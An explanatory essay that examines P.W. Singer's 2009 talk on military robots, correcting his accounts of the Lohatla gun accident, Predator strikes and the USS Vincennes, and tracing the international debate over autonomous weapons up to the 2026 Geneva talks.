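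Singer also makes the case for fighting from a distance in his article. A remote operator is not in danger or enraged by a friend's death, and can take time to decide. Marc Garlasco of Human Rights Watch told him that Israeli drones in the 2006 Lebanon war could circle for hours before their operators chose a target, while jet pilots had seconds. Another journalist used the video game comparison as praise, because the operator of an armed ground robot could pick targets "coolly".

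Ukraine has since deliberately borrowed from games. The BBC reported in July 2025 that drone units there upload video of their strikes, earn points for each Russian soldier or vehicle they hit, and can spend those points on new equipment. Unlike cubicle warriors, their pilots usually work within a few miles of the front, and Russian forces hunt them.

### The South African gun and the strikes on bin Laden

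Singer referred to accidents with military robots as "oops moments", a phrase he borrowed from the head of a robotics company. In one harmless example he gave, an armed robot spun round during a demonstration and pointed its unloaded machine gun at the invited guests. He also said that an anti-aircraft gun in South Africa had a "software glitch", turned on and killed nine soldiers.

Nine soldiers did die, at the Lohatla training centre on 12 October 2007, but almost everything else in Singer's account is wrong. Eight guns were firing side by side at targets on the ground. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, Lekota (2007), the defence minister, told parliament that the gun at the right-hand end had jammed and that technicians had repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew started again, it swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 shots along the line in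 under a second. Fifteen more soldiers were injured. The crew had set the gun to manual mode, in which soldiers aim it and clamp the barrel in place. Computerised limits on its movement applied only in electric mode.

The software theory dates from the first days after the accident, when the technology news site ITWeb reported that the army was investigating a possible glitch. The board of inquiry announced its findings on 25 January 2008, more than a year before the TED talk. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that the board found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa about a similar failure in another country. ITWeb's follow-up, *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008), noted that both the inquiry and the police had ruled out software.

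Some doubts about the inquiry remain. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht he was sure there had been negligence, because the end-stops that should have kept the gun from turning too far were apparently missing. Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows that an opposition politician was still demanding publication of the full report under a later minister. But missing end-stops and a broken pin are both mechanical faults, so the accident Singer used as a warning about robots was a mechanical one, on a gun with a crew of four.

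His other fatal examples were the three Predator strikes that were supposed to have killed Osama bin Laden. He gave no dates or places for them in either talk, so the figure of three rests on his word. One well-documented strike that fits took place on 4 February 2002, when a CIA Predator fired at three men near Zhawar Kili in eastern Afghanistan, including a tall man whom the others seemed to treat with respect. Local people told reporters that the men had been collecting scrap metal. The Pentagon insisted that the target had been appropriate but could not say who the men were. A well-known later strike, on the Pakistani village of Damadola in January 2006, targeted bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri.

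Singer called such deaths "unmanned slaughter", but the Predator at Zhawar Kili worked as intended. People misidentified the target, as they can from any aircraft. In The New Atlantis, he describes how NATO pilots over Kosovo, under orders to stay above 15,000 feet, bombed a convoy of refugees they mistook for Serbian tanks. He suggests that a drone's camera might have prevented it. In February 2010, a year after the talk, a Predator crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through the Afghan province of Uruzgan for hours and played down signs of children on board. American helicopters then attacked the convoy and killed as many as 23 civilians. Army investigators blamed the crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting. The crew had a much better view than the pilots over Kosovo, but they expected to see insurgents.

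## Science fiction and the debate over autonomous weapons

Predator crews made serious mistakes, but a person still decided each time whether to fire. Singer spent less than a minute of the TED talk on weapons that would attack without a human decision. He gave more time to science fiction, partly because he feared people would dismiss autonomous weapons as fantasy until armies were using them.

### Terminators, wizards and atomic bombs

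After announcing that a "robots revolution is upon us", Singer told the audience not to expect the governor of California at the door. The governor in 2009 was Arnold Schwarzenegger, who played the killer robot in *The Terminator*. Near the end, Singer joked that there was plenty to worry about before anyone's robot vacuum cleaner turned on them. He was distancing himself from the machine uprising familiar from films, so that listeners who found it silly would not dismiss the rest of his talk. He used other references to stress that his pictures were real, saying that nothing on the screen ran on "Vulcan technology" from *Star Trek* or the hormones of teenage wizards.

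Singer became serious in the closing minutes of the talk, when he compared denial about robots with an earlier generation's denial about atomic weapons. He didn't explain the comparison at TED, but he did at the Carnegie Council, where he said that the term "atomic weapon" and the idea of a chain reaction both came from H.G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*.

He was about half right. Wells did write about "atomic bombs" in the 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and conceived the nuclear chain reaction a year later. But Szilard's idea depended on neutrons, which nobody had discovered when Wells was writing.

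The history of the atomic bomb also provides only weak support for a warning about denial. Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to plan for international control in 1944, and a group of Manhattan Project scientists did the same in June 1945. The public could not take part in the discussion because the project was secret. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controls because neither trusted the other. Military robots were not secret in 2009, so rivalry between states was the more relevant danger.

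Singer's Wilson Quarterly essay includes an example of science fiction encouraging interest in a new weapon rather than denial. Singer writes that Wells's story "Land Ironclads" (1903) inspired Winston Churchill to champion the tank. He also writes that Jules Verne and Arthur Conan Doyle imagined submarine warfare early.

Singer returned to the Terminator at the end of the talk, saying that Hollywood had listed its top 100 heroes and top 100 villains and that only the Terminator was on both lists. At the Carnegie Council, he named the American Film Institute as the source, but the institute chose 50 of each in 2003. The Terminator ranks 22nd among the villains for the first film and 48th among the heroes for the second, though these are two different machines of the same model. The one in the second film protects people because human fighters captured and reprogrammed it, which fits Singer's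 point about the people behind the machines better than his own summary does.

At the Carnegie Council, Singer described a scene from his book in which two people at Human Rights Watch argued about which rules should apply to robots. They ended up discussing the Prime Directive, *Star Trek*'s ban on interfering with less advanced civilisations, instead of the Geneva Conventions. He thought this was funny, but also a sign of how lost the experts were.

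Singer saw no use for fictional rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The laws forbid a robot to harm a human, he pointed out, and some military robots are built to do that. The laws also require a robot to obey any human, so Ayman al-Zawahiri could order an American one to shut down. Singer thought people should be asking who may build and use such machines.

### Research on "killer robots"

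Supporters of autonomous weapons often accuse their opponents of frightening the public with images from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this claim in a survey experiment, which they summarised for Good Authority, a site where scholars write for general readers. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the questions about films first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" made people more hostile to the weapons.

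Neither the phrase nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a great deal of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter did not randomly assign how much science fiction people had seen, so the first finding cannot show that films caused the opposition. They randomized the order of the questions, so the second finding is better evidence that reminding fans of science fiction affects their views.

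In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" did not affect how many people supported a ban campaign. She concluded that campaigners were channelling a fear people already had. Her critic Michael Horowitz agreed that the public was opposed in principle, but found that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary. His reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), suggests that a military threat could change opinion more than a film does.

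So Singer's jokes probably did not turn many people for or against autonomous weapons. But these studies measured opposition, and Singer was worried about denial. Someone can oppose killer robots in a survey and still think they belong to the distant future. Singer's argument depends most on the claim that an issue is easier to ignore when it sounds like science fiction, and none of these studies tested that.

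Campaigners were also willing to use science fiction. Carpenter's *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), based on interviews with leading campaigners and observation of their events, lists two 2014 articles by Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. One is about the film *RoboCop*, and the title of the other is a warning that science fiction may become reality.

### The grandmother and the tank

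Singer did not name the four Pentagon projects he mentioned at TED, but his Wilson Quarterly essay describes some candidates. In 2004 the Army was studying armed ground robots with a "quick-draw response". In 2006 a Pentagon safety group discussed letting robots fire at hostile weapons but not at suspected combatants. Singer plainly found it absurd that a robot could then shoot at a tank but not at the people in it.

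At TED, Singer granted that robots commit no crimes of rage, but objected that a grandmother and a T-80 tank are both "just a series of zeroes and ones" to them. The objection is weak as it stands, because everything in a computer is a series of zeroes and ones, including the data that distinguish a grandmother from a tank. Singer's own article in The New Atlantis illustrates this problem by imagining a robot that confirms its target is a T-80, checks that the tank is in an authorised zone with no friendly troops or civilians within 200 metres, and then fires.

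The article then raises a much harder problem, which is that someone must decide who counts as an enemy before the checklist is useful. Singer asks whether a soldier may shoot an enemy hiding behind a child, or one planning an attack but not yet carrying it out. Lawyers disagree about such cases, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect robots to find them easier. Better cameras and software can distinguish grandmothers from tanks, but they do not determine who is a lawful target.

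Singer also spoke as if autonomous weapons were still to come, though by the definition used here some were already in service. His essay mentions more than 20 guns in Iraq and Afghanistan that detected incoming rockets and mortar rounds by radar and fired at them automatically. Soldiers called them R2-D2s, after the robot in *Star Wars*. These guns shot at munitions, which raises far fewer legal problems than shooting at people.

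### The USS *Vincennes*

Officials often told Singer that a human would always be in the loop. He replied in the *Wilson Quarterly* that the human's role had been weakening for decades, and his main example was the cruiser USS *Vincennes*. On 3 July 1988 it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, including 66 children.

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a computer system for defending against aircraft and missiles. Aegis had four modes, from "semi-automatic", in which people worked with the computer, to "casualty", in which the computer fought as if the whole crew were dead. It was in semi-automatic mode when, in Singer's account, it displayed the airliner as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The plane's steady course and civilian radio signal suggested otherwise, but none of the 18 people in the command crew questioned the identification.

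The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but crew members, who were in a gunfight with Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them. They had also linked it to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft. The Navy had good reason to protect the reputation of an expensive system, and critics blamed Aegis's displays for making the altitude hard to follow. Even so, the crew's main failure was misreading correct data rather than trusting a computer that was wrong.

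Singer's other, stronger example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft that the system had classified as enemy missiles. Crews had only seconds to object. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained the crews to trust the software.

Singer expected armies to keep making exceptions to human control. Commanders want one person to supervise many robots, but operators performed 50 percent worse on average when controlling two drones instead of one. An enemy can jam the radio link, so officers want the robot to be able to continue without it. A person may also be too slow to return a sniper's fire. Because each exception is reasonable by itself, Singer thought that together they would remove people from the decision to fire.

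### Singer's proposals for the law

Singer proposed no rules at TED, but in The New Atlantis he wrote that countries must either ban armed autonomous robots soon or start working out legal answers. If they chose to build them, he wanted these rules:

- A robot may use only non-lethal weapons on its own, and a person must authorise any lethal one.
- A robot's right to defend itself must be limited. Singer objected to a Pentagon interpretation that let drones fire first at a threat such as an anti-aircraft radar.
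- Makers and commanders must answer for what the robot does. A programmer whose mistake destroys a village should face criminal prosecution, and a commander is responsible if a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm.

The first rule would require a human to authorise every lethal attack. It is clear and easy to defend, but Singer's evidence suggests it would not be enough. The officers of the *Vincennes* authorised the missiles that shot down an Iranian airliner, so they would have complied with it. A useful rule would also have to specify how much time and information the person needs.

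In 2002 an American F-16 pilot in Afghanistan bombed Canadian troops on a training exercise without waiting for permission, killing four of them, and the Air Force found him guilty of dereliction of duty. A Navy officer asked Singer who would be accountable if an autonomous aircraft had done it: the programmers, the squadron's commander or the general who had approved its use. To address this problem, Singer wanted records of everyone involved, from the designer to the commander in the field, so that each would know in advance what they were responsible for.

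Singer expected opposition. Steven Metz of the Army War College told him that many Americans saw international law as a way for weaker enemies to constrain their country. Singer replied that societies which keep to their values win in the end, and quoted an Air Force general who agreed. Singer offers little evidence for this appealing view of history.

### The debate from 2007 to 2013

Others had already raised most of these questions. In a Guardian article in August 2007, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, called for international rules. The same year the philosopher Robert Sparrow published "Killer Robots", which argues that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a truly autonomous weapon, because its programmers and commander could not predict its choices and punishing a machine is pointless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong. Singer's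 rule holds commanders responsible for foreseeable harm, so it doesn't fully answer Sparrow's concern about harm that nobody could foresee.

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology was more hopeful. He designed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war or the robot's orders. Arkin thought robots needed only to be better than soldiers, and he cited an Army survey in which fewer than half the soldiers and marines in Iraq agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. The governor resembles Singer's T-80 checklist and has the same weakness, because both depend on the robot recognising a civilian. In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen asked more broadly how to build ethical judgement into any machine, and thought engineers would need both written principles and learning from experience.

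Governments and campaigners joined the debate a few years later. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It set up extra reviews for some weapons but did not require a person to approve each attack. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that included Human Rights Watch, started in London in April 2013.

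Singer was early to the debate but not first, and it is hard to show that his talk influenced it. No known UN, congressional or campaign document credits the talk, though Singer testified about unmanned systems before a House subcommittee in March 2010, and Carpenter's study of the campaign cites his book *Wired for War*. The talk may have introduced more people to the subject than Sharkey's or Sparrow's writing did, but Sharkey and Sparrow, unlike Singer, helped to found an organisation in 2009 that pressed for arms control.

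### The decision in Geneva

Singer told the Carnegie Council that people write laws only after a disaster, and gave the Geneva Conventions and the landmine treaty as examples. But in 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them widely. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they have also discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule.

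Frustration with this procedure led the UN General Assembly to open a parallel discussion. In December 2024 it called for informal talks in New York in 2025, as Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. In Geneva, 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the final report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of countries now wanted to negotiate binding rules.

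The treaty's members met again in November to decide what to do next. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year. Early on 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an agreement that may create no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

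Experts will keep drafting the text until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). The Guardian blamed Russia for the failure to agree on a treaty, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed both Russia and the United States.

There is still no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, and in 2019 the countries in the Geneva talks agreed that people cannot transfer their responsibility for using a weapon to a machine, a principle close to Singer's. No international rule limits autonomous weapons to non-lethal force. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. This ban would still allow automatic guns to shoot at rockets.

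In a joint statement before the Geneva conference, quoted in PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross said that autonomous weapons were "not part of a distant future". Russia and the United States already accepted that the technology was real. The obstacle was that both were developing it and did not want a treaty to restrict them.

### How far weapons choose their own targets

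Some weapons have chosen their own targets for decades. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it, without an operator choosing that particular radar. UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating soldiers in Libya the year before and were able to attack without a link to an operator. The experts did not establish whether the drones had attacked anyone on their own.

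In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots names Ukraine as a place where armies are now deploying autonomous weapons. Many of the drones that people call autonomous are more limited. The pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the link. Because a person selects the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, but they do fit the exception for jamming that Singer described in 2009.

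A smaller number of drones appear able to choose their own targets. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian model, the V2U, could search for and select targets with its onboard computer. Ukraine has an interest in making Russian weapons sound alarming, but it had captured examples to examine. It is much harder to find out how often either side lets a drone choose. A wreck may show what the software could do but not whether a pilot was in control during the attack, and the same drone can often operate with or without one.
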